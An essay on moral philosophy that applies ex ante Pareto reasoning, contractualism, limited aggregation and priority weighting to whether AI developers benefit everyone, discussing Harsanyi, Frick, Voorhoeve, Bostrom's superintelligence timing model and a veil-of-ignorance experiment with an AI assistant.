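A defender of Harsanyi can answer that being passed over without a chance is itself bad for Bob. If so, the two outcomes differ in welfare, and a sum that includes this harm will favour the toss. Chappell goes further on his blog, Philosophy, et cetera (2014). If a lifeboat can reach only one of two people and the one to the east is slightly closer, he thinks the shorter distance is a good enough reason to row east without tossing a coin.

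Harsanyi's argument at most identifies the policy that an impartial person would choose. It doesn't establish that any real person gains in prospect, whatever one thinks of the coin toss. The translator's prospects depend on what people actually know about her.

### Acting for one person at a time

The philosopher Caspar Hare (2016) starts from real ignorance. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, he argues that we should do whatever is "expectedly best for everybody", and that moral theories that sometimes forbid this are mistaken. These include some forms of egalitarianism, some forms of priority weighting, and theories that forbid certain ways of treating people whatever the benefits.

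He builds the argument from dealings with individuals. It works roughly like this for the ten people:

1. Suppose each of them lives in a different town and the developer decides about each town separately. It can give a resident a 90% chance of gaining 5 and a 10% chance of losing 20, or a certain gain of 2. If only she is affected, it is fine to choose the gamble, because it is in her expected interests.
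2. The same is true in each of the other nine towns.
3. Suppose that a hidden number from 1 to 10 determines in which town the gamble will fail. Each resident still has a 10% chance of losing, so the developer's reasons for acting on her behalf are the same as before.
4. Taken together, the ten decisions are policy A. If each was permissible, the whole should be too.

One worry is that individually harmless acts can be wrong in combination. A doctor can reasonably prescribe an antibiotic to each of her patients, but if every doctor does so, the drug stops working, because each prescription makes the others less effective. But in the ten towns, nothing the developer does in one town changes anyone's chances in another.

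An egalitarian might still object to the unequal outcome. With one hidden number, the developer knows that one resident will end up at 5 while the other nine have 30. Hare can ask on whose behalf the developer should refuse the gamble, since refusing would worsen every resident's prospects. The egalitarian has to say that inequality can make an outcome worse even when avoiding it is in nobody's expected interests.

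Johann Frick gave a related defence in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an act is permissible if one can justify it to each person affected, with their complaints compared one at a time and not added up. Frick asks whether those complaints should be about outcomes or prospects.

Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none, so about 1,000 children will die, though nobody knows which ones. Frick thinks we may choose the second vaccine. A parent thinking only of her own child could reasonably prefer it, and so could every other parent, so we can justify the choice to each child. If complaints concerned outcomes, we would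 have to choose the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

Then he changes what people know. Suppose a third vaccine would fully protect 999,000 children but do nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can identify by a gene. As many children would die as were expected to before, but now 1,000 particular children are certain to die if we use this vaccine, and they have an overwhelming complaint against it.

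Frick's view might seem to allow a state to pick people at random and force them into lethal medical experiments that save many more lives, since the scheme improves everyone's prospects before the draw. Frick replies that each stage of a policy must be justifiable to each person, given what we know at that stage. After the draw, somebody has to force a particular person into the laboratory, and that person has every reason to object. The vaccine passes this test because, once the children have had their injections, nobody has to do anything further to those who will die.

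This condition matters for AI developers, who release one model after another. When OpenAI published its charter in 2018, perhaps no one could say whose work a language model would take over, so AGI may have improved nearly everyone's prospects. A release in 2026 is a later stage, and its developer has to justify it to translators using what people know about translation now.

### Deciding as one would with full information

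Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve reject Harsanyi's Pareto principle, on which we should choose whatever gives everyone the best prospects. One of their examples is routine cancer screening for a group of women at fairly low risk. For each woman, the cost and discomfort of screening slightly outweigh the expected benefit, so skipping it gives everyone better prospects. But screening would greatly help the few who have an undiagnosed cancer and would otherwise be among the worst off.

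Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve advise deciding as you would with full information, when you know what that decision would be. Suppose a developer gives enough priority to the worst off that it would choose policy B if it knew who would lose under A. The loser could be any of the ten people, but whoever it was, a fully informed developer would choose B for that person's sake. The developer therefore knows that full information would lead it to choose B. If it chose A, it would be taking advantage of its ignorance to do something it would refuse to do if it knew the facts.

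We can't always choose as we would with full information. A doctor may know that one of two drugs would cure her patient and the other would kill him, without knowing which is which. If she knew, she would use the cure, but since she doesn't, she should use a third drug that helps a little. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument avoids this problem because the informed developer would make the same choice in all ten cases.

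A better reply is that the argument only persuades someone who already prefers B when the loser is known. A utilitarian would choose A in all ten cases, since the total is higher. Hare also considers deferring to a better-informed self in his 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness*. Chappell's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Hare's example of a rescuer who can row left to save one person in three hours or right to save another in two and a half, but doesn't know who is where. If she knew that Andy was on one side and Ben on the other, she might have no preference between saving Andy in two and a half hours and saving Ben in three. Since she doesn't know, going right gives both of them better prospects, which Hare takes to be a reason to go right when there is no reason to go left. But he grants that the choice between the two principles is a "difficult, open problem".

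Voorhoeve's later work explains why it might matter whose prospects they are. In one of his examples, a pregnant woman will develop one of two equally likely conditions, either of which would leave her child with a merely tolerable life, at a welfare of 30. Researchers can develop a treatment that raises this to 90 for one condition and does nothing for the other, or one that raises it to slightly less than 60 for both. If the same child, Chad, will be born in either case, Voorhoeve would choose the first treatment because it gives Chad higher expected welfare. But suppose that Dylan will be born if the mother develops the curable condition, and Ed if she develops the other. The numbers are the same, but the first treatment can now help only Dylan. Voorhoeve would accept a slightly lower expected total to give Dylan and Ed equal prospects.

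If nobody knows anything about who will lose under policy A, each of the ten is in much the same position as Chad. The more people know, the more some of the ten resemble Ed.

### When people can name the likely losers

Suppose one of the ten people is a translator, and exactly one person will lose under policy A. If someone's chance of being the loser is *p*, her expected gain is

5 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* = 5 − 25*p*

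She gains in prospect only if *p* is below 20%, and she does better under A than under B only if *p* is below 12%. The table shows what happens as the translator's risk rises and the other nine share the rest equally.

| Translator's chance of losing | Chance for each of the others | Translator's expected gain | Expected gain for each of the others | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | +2.5 | +2.5 | +25 |
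| 19% | 9% | +0.25 | +2.75 | +25 |
| 28% | 8% | −2 | +3 | +25 |
| 100% | 0% | −20 | +5 | +25 |

The expected total is the same in every row, so someone who accepts the aggregate reading chooses A whatever anyone knows about the translator. At 19%, A still improves the prospects of all ten, but the translator would be better off with B. At 28%, A makes her prospects worse, and the developer can no longer claim to be acting in everyone's expected interests.

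She doesn't need to be certain of losing for this to happen, so evidence about groups matters even though it can't identify individual victims. If AI caused even part of the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, those who trained for such jobs face worse odds than others. A furniture worker in North Hickory could have learned from his industry's import figures that his chances were worse than a nurse's.

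If gaining in prospect were enough, a developer would also have a reason not to research who AI harms. As long as it has no idea who will lose, it can say that everyone's prospects are good, and the research could only make its promise harder to keep. The obvious remedy is to judge people's prospects by what the developer could reasonably find out as well as by what it knows.

Anna Mahtani (2017) raises a deeper problem in *The ex ante pareto principle*, where she argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to her. Suppose we know the ten people by name and each name has a one in ten chance of belonging to the loser. Under these names, everyone gains 2.5 in prospect. We could also refer to the same ten people by what will happen to them, as "the person whose job the system takes over" or "the person who gains most from the new drugs". The person whose job the system takes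 over is then certain to lose. Whether Policy A is better in prospect for everyone therefore depends on how we refer to them.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, a later paper by Mahtani, argues that almost every choice of policy allows many rival sets of descriptions, so the problem isn't limited to odd phrases. The title refers to the logician Gottlob Frege's observation that someone can know a thing under one name and fail to recognise it under another. Mahtani favours a strict solution, on which an option counts as better in prospect for everyone only if it is better under all acceptable descriptions. Policy A would usually fail this test.

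Some philosophers reply that this is too strict. When a doctor tosses a coin to decide who gets a single dose, Ann and Bob each have an even chance, but "the person who loses the toss" has none. If that description counted, a coin toss would no longer be a fair way to allocate anything. Another reply is to allow only descriptions that identify somebody, as a name usually does. This would preserve the claim that A improves everyone's prospects in cases where nobody has any idea who will lose. But "the translator" also identifies her to her colleagues, so that description would still count.

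### What people choose for an AI assistant

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what people would choose if they didn't know their own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from DeepMind, tested this with an AI assistant in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

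Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees for a small cash bonus, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. The participant chose which of two principles an AI assistant would follow. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with dense fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. Half of the conditions put participants behind a veil, so that they chose before learning which field was theirs. In the control condition they knew their field first. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed the others were human.

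The table gives the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged behind the veil, divided by the odds in the control condition.

| Study | What was different | Participants recruited | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | A game that participants actually played | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
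| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of descriptions | 235 | No significant effect |

Most people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. The paper doesn't give exact shares, but Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, describe a chart in which almost 75% did so. They put the control group's share at almost 25% but also at about half the veil group's, and these can't both be right. The 25% figure fits the first study's odds ratio better, since shares of 75% and 25% give an odds ratio of 9. They also write that the pattern held in all five versions of the game, although the fifth study found no significant effect.

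Weidinger and colleagues then moved participants to a new field and asked whether they would make the same choice again. Some had an incentive to switch because their original principle would no longer help them. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% in the control condition. Among those who had chosen to maximize the harvest, 29% kept their choice in the veil condition and 33% in the control condition.

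These results count against Harsanyi's prediction that people behind a veil would maximize the overall return. Someone who cared only about her expected bonus would have chosen the larger harvest, and with at most £1.50 at stake, she had little reason to be cautious. Attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices in the first study, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2%. Harsanyi's argument requires people to treat the choice as a gamble on their own behalf, and participants don't seem to have done so. He could reply that his theory is about what a rational, impartial person should choose, and that many people don't reason that way.

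The game also differs from policy A in that the assistant only added trees, so nobody ended up with fewer than they would have had without it. Participants were deciding who should get a benefit, and under either principle some players got little or no help. Neither principle meets the each-person reading, and we can't infer from a majority for one of them how people would weigh a loss of 20 for one person against gains of 5 for each of nine others.

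An earlier American experiment is closer to the example of the ten people. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked participants about a hospital that could take oxygen from one patient to save nine others. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten patients. This made them more likely to approve of saving the nine, as Harsanyi would have expected. The veil may therefore lead people to favour the worst off when they share out benefits, and the greater number when lives are at stake on both sides.

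No one seems to have directly repeated the DeepMind experiments. The researchers told Nautilus that their work was a proof of concept with a relatively small British sample. Dolan (2023) reports in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”* that they hoped others would try it in other regions and cultures.

Research on related questions has mixed results. In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) surveyed earlier studies and found that people choose differently behind a veil than when deciding for others as a planner. They concluded that a majority wouldn't necessarily support policies that give priority to the worst off. In a laboratory experiment described in UniDistance Suisse's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, asking people for their moral views behind a veil made them less selfish but also made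 them disagree more about what was fair.

The options offered to participants matter too. In an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, 34 groups of five students considered four principles, including maximizing the lowest income, maximizing the average, and maximizing the average subject to a guaranteed minimum. The guaranteed minimum was popular, but DeepMind's participants did not have that option. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents' judgments could differ from people's and depended on the model and language used, so AI agents are a poor substitute for asking more people.

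### Would everyone alive want superintelligence at the same time?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies reasoning about prospects to the question of when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive now. He leaves out future generations, whom Anthropic's purpose of long-term benefit presumably includes.

His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

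(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. If people care less about years further in the future, the later centuries count for little. At the 3% yearly discount rate that Bostrom uses in much of the paper, his formulas put the threshold at about 44%.

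He then allows for delay, which gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. In most of his models the best delay is modest, often a few months or years. He suggests moving quickly until AGI is technically possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers can study the actual system at that point. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't think the analysis supports any particular policy by itself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his online post of the paper, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

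All of this concerns people's average prospects, and Bostrom accepts that the best timing differs from person to person. His formula for delay can show by how much. Let *m₀* be someone's yearly risk of death before the launch and *m₁* her risk after a successful one, let *p₀* be the risk of catastrophe today, and let *r* be the rate at which safety work reduces it. Without discounting, the best time to launch is

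*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln( *p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) ÷ (*m₀* − *m₁*) )

or immediately, if that comes out negative. Suppose the risk today is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. For people with different life expectancies, the formulas give these results:

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk, if the choice is now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | None |
| 40 | 97.1% | 9.4 years |
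| 60 | 95.7% | 12.7 years |

If the choice is to launch now or never, what is best for the average person is best for nearly everyone, since even a young person has far more to gain than to lose. But people's interests differ on when to launch. If developers wait 9.4 years because that is best for the average person, someone with five years left has only about a 15% chance of living to see the launch. Her expected remaining life is about 180 years, compared with 700 if they launch today. Someone with 60 years left can also expect 700 years from an immediate launch, but almost 1,000 if developers wait 12.7 years. A heart patient can choose when to have an operation, but the launch date is the same for everyone.

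Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Priority weighting would therefore make the best date earlier. He rejects the opposing view that a life of about 70 years is already full and further years add little, which would favour the young and a longer delay. His reason is that people with restored health would have as much to look forward to at 70 as at 20. People also care about one another, so a grandmother might accept a later date for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want an earlier one for hers.

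An immediate launch at a risk of 50% improves the prospects of all three people in the table compared with never launching. A developer that took "benefits all of humanity" to be about prospects could therefore say it had kept its promise, even though the launch had an even chance of killing everyone and so benefiting nobody in fact.

Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under his simple model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average rises from 40 years to 42. Critics have cited this as a reason to distrust the model. If nobody knew who would survive, each person's prospects would be the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who finds killing 97% of people monstrous but the gamble merely reckless must think that something matters besides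 prospects.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the conclusion itself, calling the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about AI killing him before he turns 65.

Bostrom also assumes that the new medicine would reach everybody, and sets aside questions about which countries or people would benefit most. His claim that the poor should want an earlier launch depends on the assumption that everybody gets the medicine. If a woman with 40 years left would never get the treatment and her life wouldn't otherwise improve, her expected remaining life with the launch is (1 − *x*) × 40 years. This is less than 40 at any risk above zero, so she loses in prospect however much the average rises.

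## May many small gains outweigh a few grave losses?

Under policy A, the tenth person loses four times as much as each of the others gains. A sum can also approve trades in which each gain is millions of times smaller than the loss, as long as enough people gain. Suppose a woman of 30 dies and loses 50 years of life, or about 26 million minutes. If ten million people each save three minutes a day, they save 30 million minutes in a single day. A saved minute is worth less than a minute of life, since the people who save it would have been alive anyway. But even at a tenth of the value, the total gain exceeds her loss after nine days.

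A utilitarian can value saved minutes at much less than that. But if each saved minute has any value, enough of them will outweigh a death, and many people find this conclusion harder to accept than policy A.

### The transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that a man called Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his rescuers would have to take the station off the air for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait.

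For someone who adds up welfare, the answer depends on how many people are watching. If the hour of pain lowers Jones's welfare by 1,000 units and the interruption lowers each viewer's by 0.001, then on that view the rescuers should wait whenever there are more than a million viewers. Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once, however large the audience is. Under his contractualism, the rescuers have to compare complaints one at a time, and no viewer can complain on behalf of the whole audience. Jones has the stronger complaint because an hour of agony is far worse than missing 15 minutes of football.

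This applies the separateness of persons, since no viewer suffers anything like what Jones suffers. But the same reasoning would have a doctor save one person from death rather than a million from paralysis. Scanlon wanted to avoid that result, so he suggested that lesser harms can count together if each is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes his later remark that this part of his theory seemed to him the "least satisfactory" in the book.

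### Speed limits and headaches

The American philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks most people already accept trades of the kind Scanlon rejects. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, imagines that killing one innocent person would relieve a vast number of people of a minor headache. He defends the view that enough headaches would be worse than the death, partly by pointing to speed limits:

1. A lower national speed limit would save many lives every year.
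2. Its main cost would be a small inconvenience to each of a great many drivers.
3. Most people don't think a government acts wrongly in keeping the higher limit.
4. Most people therefore accept that enough small conveniences can outweigh some deaths.

Similar trades occur in law. Discussing American accident law in *Pricelessness and Life*, Keating (2005) writes that we must trade lives against goods "as mundane as mere convenience".

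The United States repealed its national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in 1995, and Morris (2011) cites an estimate that 12,545 people died as a result over the next ten years. Vox describes a 2004 study by the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone of an earlier change, in 1987, after which average speeds rose by about two miles an hour and fatality rates by about 35%. They estimated that drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. That is only 14 years, and many of the victims would have lived much longer. So someone who simply added up hours would probably have opposed the higher limit, and people who accepted it may not have known what trade-off they were making. But Norcross's argument doesn't depend on this particular limit being right, because hardly anyone wants a limit of 20 miles an hour on motorways, which would save still more lives.

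A better reply is that drivers take the risk for their own convenience. If a faster road improves every driver's prospects, we can justify it to each of them without adding up benefits across people. Scanlon similarly thought that people may build transmitters, with reasonable precautions, even though some workers will probably get hurt. Once Jones is under the equipment, his prospects are terrible, and nobody can justify delaying his rescue to him in this way.

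Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, has a second argument, which makes this reply harder to use:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that all of them have a headache for a day.
3. It is therefore better that one person dies than that five million people have a headache for a day.

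The first step seems right because the risks will kill five people on average. The second seems right because a person with a headache will willingly drive to a pharmacy for tablets, even though the drive carries a small risk of death.

Someone can reject the conclusion by rejecting either step. If complaints depend on people's prospects, the first step fails, because a certain death gives one person a far stronger complaint than a tiny risk gives anyone else. If complaints depend on outcomes, the second step fails, because at least one of the five million will almost certainly die and nobody dies of a headache. Both answers are uncomfortable, since the first accepts five expected deaths to prevent one and the second implies that five million people should stay at home with their headaches.

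*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), a post on Chappell's blog, discusses another argument against refusing to add up small benefits. Derek Parfit considers the claim that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute. Suppose a community of just over a million people faces this choice once for each member. If it always chooses the year, everyone gets one extra year. If it always chooses the minutes, everyone gets about a million of them, or 1.9 years, so refusing to add up the minutes leaves each member about 11 months worse off.

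That is a strong objection to ignoring small gains one decision at a time, but a much weaker defence of policy A, because in Parfit's community the people who lose the year also get the minutes. A critic of adding can accept his conclusion too by looking at all the decisions together, since each person then has a nontrivial 1.9 years at stake rather than one minute.

### Setting slight claims aside

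Most people's judgments seem to lie somewhere between Scanlon's comparisons of one person with another and a simple sum. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two of them. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. His explanation is a form of limited aggregation, the view that we may add up smaller claims against a larger one only if they are serious enough in comparison with it. It has five parts:

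1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when we can't satisfy them all.
3. A person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain, and the worse off she would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest competing claim.
5. We should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

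The fourth part needs a way to tell which claims are strong enough. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015), a later paper, explains the test by asking us to take the position of the person with the weaker claim. We imagine that she cares about herself as much as morality allows, and ask whether she could put her own claim ahead of a stranger's stronger one. A man who is about to become paraplegic may spend his money on his own treatment, even if it could have saved a stranger's life. So his claim is relevant, and enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. But he may not let a stranger die to spare himself a headache, so headaches don't count against a death, however many there are.

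Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a European philosophy mailing list. About 64% gave the answers his view implies, that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh saving one life but no number of headaches could. Another 31% would save the life in either case, and 4% thought enough of either harm could outweigh it. He warns that the sample is unrepresentative even of philosophers, since people interested in the question were more likely to respond.

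His test doesn't give an exact ratio, so applying it to policy A takes some judgment. Compared with doing nothing, A gives each of nine people 5 units and takes 20 from the tenth. Suppose one of the nine had to choose between gaining 5 units herself and sparing a stranger a loss of 20. Most people would probably let her keep the 5, since it is a fifth of her welfare and matters far more than avoiding a headache. The claims of the nine are then relevant, and they total 45 against 20. The tenth person's claim is stronger per unit because she would be left at 5, but A still passes unless each of her units counts for more than 2.25 of theirs.

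The case for A is weaker when the alternative is B. Each of the nine has only 3 units at stake, while the tenth has 22. If a claim to 3 units is too small to count against a claim to 22, the developer should set aside all nine claims and choose B. Even if the nine claims count, the tenth person's 22 units outweigh the others' combined 27 if each of her units counts for more than about 1.23 of theirs. So limited aggregation probably allows A when the alternative is to do nothing, but probably rules it out when B is available.

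Voorhoeve discusses only help against natural harms such as disease, whereas the tenth person would have been fine if the developer had done nothing. I may buy medicine to save my own legs rather than a stranger's life, but I may not kill the stranger to save my legs. If the test were what each of the nine may *do* to somebody else for the sake of 5 units, their claims would look much weaker.

### A lifeboat and four hospital wards

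Voorhoeve's principle works well when everyone on one side has the same thing at stake, but Tomlin (2017) shows in *On Limited Aggregation* how it can go wrong when their stakes differ.

Suppose a lifeboat can reach either 100 people facing a mild impairment or ten facing a severe one. Mild impairments are relevant to severe ones, so the crew should save the 100. Then the crew learns that somebody in the group of 100 is dying. Mild impairments aren't relevant to death, so if we measure every claim against the strongest one present, the 100 mild claims no longer count. That leaves one death against ten severe impairments, and Tomlin assumes that the ten outweigh it. Under this rule, the crew must now save the ten instead, because the larger group also includes a dying person.

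We could instead decide whether each claim counts by comparing it only with the strongest claim on the other side. Tomlin's counterexample to this version starts with one dying person against ten people facing severe impairment, where the ten narrowly win. We then add one person facing a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. The one person's claim counts because the strongest opposing claim is a severe impairment, while the billion claims don't count because the strongest claim opposing them is a death. The single mild impairment can therefore tip the decision towards the dying person, even though a billion people on the other side have the same claim.

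Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, avoids both results by adding up either all the claims or none of them. If one person has much more at stake than anyone whose interests conflict with hers, we should help her. Otherwise, we should add up everyone's claims. In the lifeboat case, a death isn't much worse than a severe impairment, so all the claims count and the crew carries on towards the 101.

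Rüger's view has its own problem. On this view, we should save Ann's life rather than cure any number of sore throats. Now suppose we can save either Ann and Dave, or Bob and a great many people with sore throats. Because Bob's life is also at stake, nobody has much more to lose than everyone on the other side. The sore throats therefore count, and if there are enough of them, we should save Bob's group and let two people die rather than one. Rüger accepts this, on the grounds that Bob's claim changes what we can say to Ann.

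Joe Horton raised a different problem in 2018. Hart (2024) presents it with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Hart assumes that two lost fingers match one lost limb, two lost limbs match one case of paraplegia, and two cases of paraplegia match one death, but that a lost finger is too slight to count against a death. The last column of the table uses the same ratios without that restriction, with a finger worth 1 point and a life worth 8.

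| Choice | Limited aggregation saves | A simple sum saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 life or 5 limbs | The limbs | The limbs, by 10 to 8 |
| 100 people from paraplegia or 1,000 fingers | The fingers | The fingers, by 1,000 to 400 |
| 1 life or 1,000 fingers | The life | The fingers, by 1,000 to 8 |
| 100 people from paraplegia or 5 limbs | The 100 people | The 100 people, by 400 to 10 |
| 1 life and 100 people from paraplegia, or 5 limbs and 1,000 fingers | Disputed | The limbs and fingers, by 1,010 to 408 |

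The last choice combines the first two, in which saving the limbs and fingers took priority, and also the third and fourth, in which it did not. So whichever side a believer in limited aggregation chooses in the last case, they must decide against two groups they favored when considering each separately. Horton considered the problem fatal.

Hart argues that this is less strange than it looks, because claims affect one another's relevance. A football team can lose even though each of its players is better than his opposite number. Hart would save the life and the 100 people facing paraplegia. He defends this with a rule he calls Match by Closeness, under which we first match each claim with the most similar claim on the other side. The five lost limbs are closest to the cases of paraplegia, which outweigh them. Nothing relevant is then left to set against the death. Saving the limbs and fingers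 would be much harder to defend, because a hospital that had chosen one life over 1,000 fingers would then switch sides after 100 people facing paraplegia joined the dying man and only five facing the loss of a limb joined the other group.

Horton also objected that the answer could depend on the length of someone's arms, because a person who can press two buttons at once makes one combined choice, while a person who can reach only one at a time makes two separate choices. Hart replies that what matters is whether one choice limits the other. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that the view also fails in cases involving risk. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, answers that the same problem arises whenever someone makes several decisions in a row, so risk isn't its real source, and that we should reject Horton's principles about such series instead.

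In *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, Liao and Lim (2024) replace comparisons between claims with a fixed threshold. If the threshold lies between losing a finger and losing a limb, no number of lost fingers ever outweighs a lost limb, a case of paraplegia or a death, and the inconsistency in the table disappears. The drawback is that a harm just below the threshold can't outweigh one just above it, even if a million times as many people suffer the lesser harm.

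A simple sum needs none of these repairs, but at Hart's exchange rates it lets nine lost fingers outweigh a life, through a series of trades that each looked reasonable. Norcross uses a similar chain to get from deaths to headaches. Defenders of limited aggregation have to break the chain by denying that such judgments carry over from one comparison to the next. Most of them think this is worth it, and I think their answer is more believable in the case of a death against headaches, though every version of their view has some odd results.

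### Giving extra weight to the worse off

Priority weighting changes the sum but still counts everyone's claim. It converts each person's welfare into a value using a concave function, which rises more slowly as welfare increases, and then adds up the values. If the function is the square root, a fall in welfare from 25 to 5 counts about 2.6 times as much as a fall from 100 to 80, although both are losses of 20.

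Square roots gave policy B the higher score when Harsanyi's theorem was at issue. Measured against doing nothing, the two policies score as follows:

A: 9 × (√30 − √25) + (√5 − √25) ≈ 4.30 − 2.76 ≈ +1.53

B: 10 × (√27 − √25) ≈ +1.96

Policy A comes second, but its score is still positive, so someone using square roots would carry it out if B weren't available, leaving the tenth person at 5.

A more sharply curved function gives her loss more weight. The table's units differ from row to row, so scores can be compared only within a row.

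| Value of a welfare of *w* | Score of A | Score of B | Winners A needs to beat doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (simple sum) | +25 | +20 | 5 |
| √*w* | +1.53 | +1.96 | 6 |
| ln *w* | +0.03 | +0.77 | 9 |
| −1 ÷ *w* | −0.10 | +0.03 | 25 |

With the last function, A fails because it has only nine winners. With 25, it would pass again. Priority weighting raises the number of people who have to gain before the tenth person may lose, but it doesn't give her a veto. As Voorhoeve points out, standard versions also imply that enough headaches outweigh a death, though it takes more of them than on a simple sum. (The logarithm is an exception at the extreme. It falls without limit as welfare approaches zero, so no number of gains could justify reducing someone to exactly zero. Standard versions keep the extra weight finite.)

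### A product that saves minutes and costs lives

Suppose that an AI assistant saves each of 500 million users two minutes a day but contributes to 20 deaths a year, perhaps in the way several US states allege ChatGPT has. Each victim loses 50 years of life. These figures are invented, but a developer could realistically face this problem.

Each user saves about 12 hours a year. Together they save about 694,000 years, while the victims lose 1,000 years of life. On a simple sum, the product passes unless a saved hour is worth less than about 1/700 of an hour of life. If priority weighting counts each of the victims' lost years ten times, that threshold rises to about 1/70.

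Limited aggregation supports the opposite verdict, since nobody may let a stranger die to save herself 12 hours. But over 40 years, a user saves nearly 490 hours, or about 12 working weeks. It is less obvious that she would have to give up that much time to save a stranger's life, so the verdict may depend on whether the developer considers one year or a lifetime. It also depends on what else the product does. If it gives medical advice that saves even a few lives, all the saved minutes may count as well under Rüger's version.

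| View | Verdict on the product | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | Probably passes | The size of every significant gain and loss, and what a saved hour is worth in hours of life |
| Priority weighting | Probably passes | All of that, plus how well off the winners and losers are and how much extra weight to give the worse off |
| Limited aggregation | Probably fails if users only save time | The gravest losses, and whether anyone's gain is serious beside them |
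| Each-person reading | Fails | Whether anyone ends up worse off |

Every view needs an estimate of how many people would have died without the product, which is hard to get. A user who dies after talking to a chatbot might have died anyway, and a user it persuaded to call a doctor will probably never appear in any statistics. Average benefits are not enough to apply limited aggregation, because a developer could have millions of users who save two minutes and a few thousand whose lives the product transforms, and only the second group may have claims that count.

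Developers can also change a product rather than withdraw it. Suppose a safeguard would prevent ten of the 20 deaths but slow each user down by one second a day. Together, users would lose about 5,800 years of time each year, and the people saved would gain 500 years of life. On a simple sum, the developer should leave the safeguard out if a saved minute is worth more than about 9% of a minute of life. If the victims' years count ten times as much, the threshold rises to about 86%. Limited aggregation requires the safeguard whatever a saved minute is worth, because each user loses only about six minutes a year, and nobody could put that ahead of a stranger's life.
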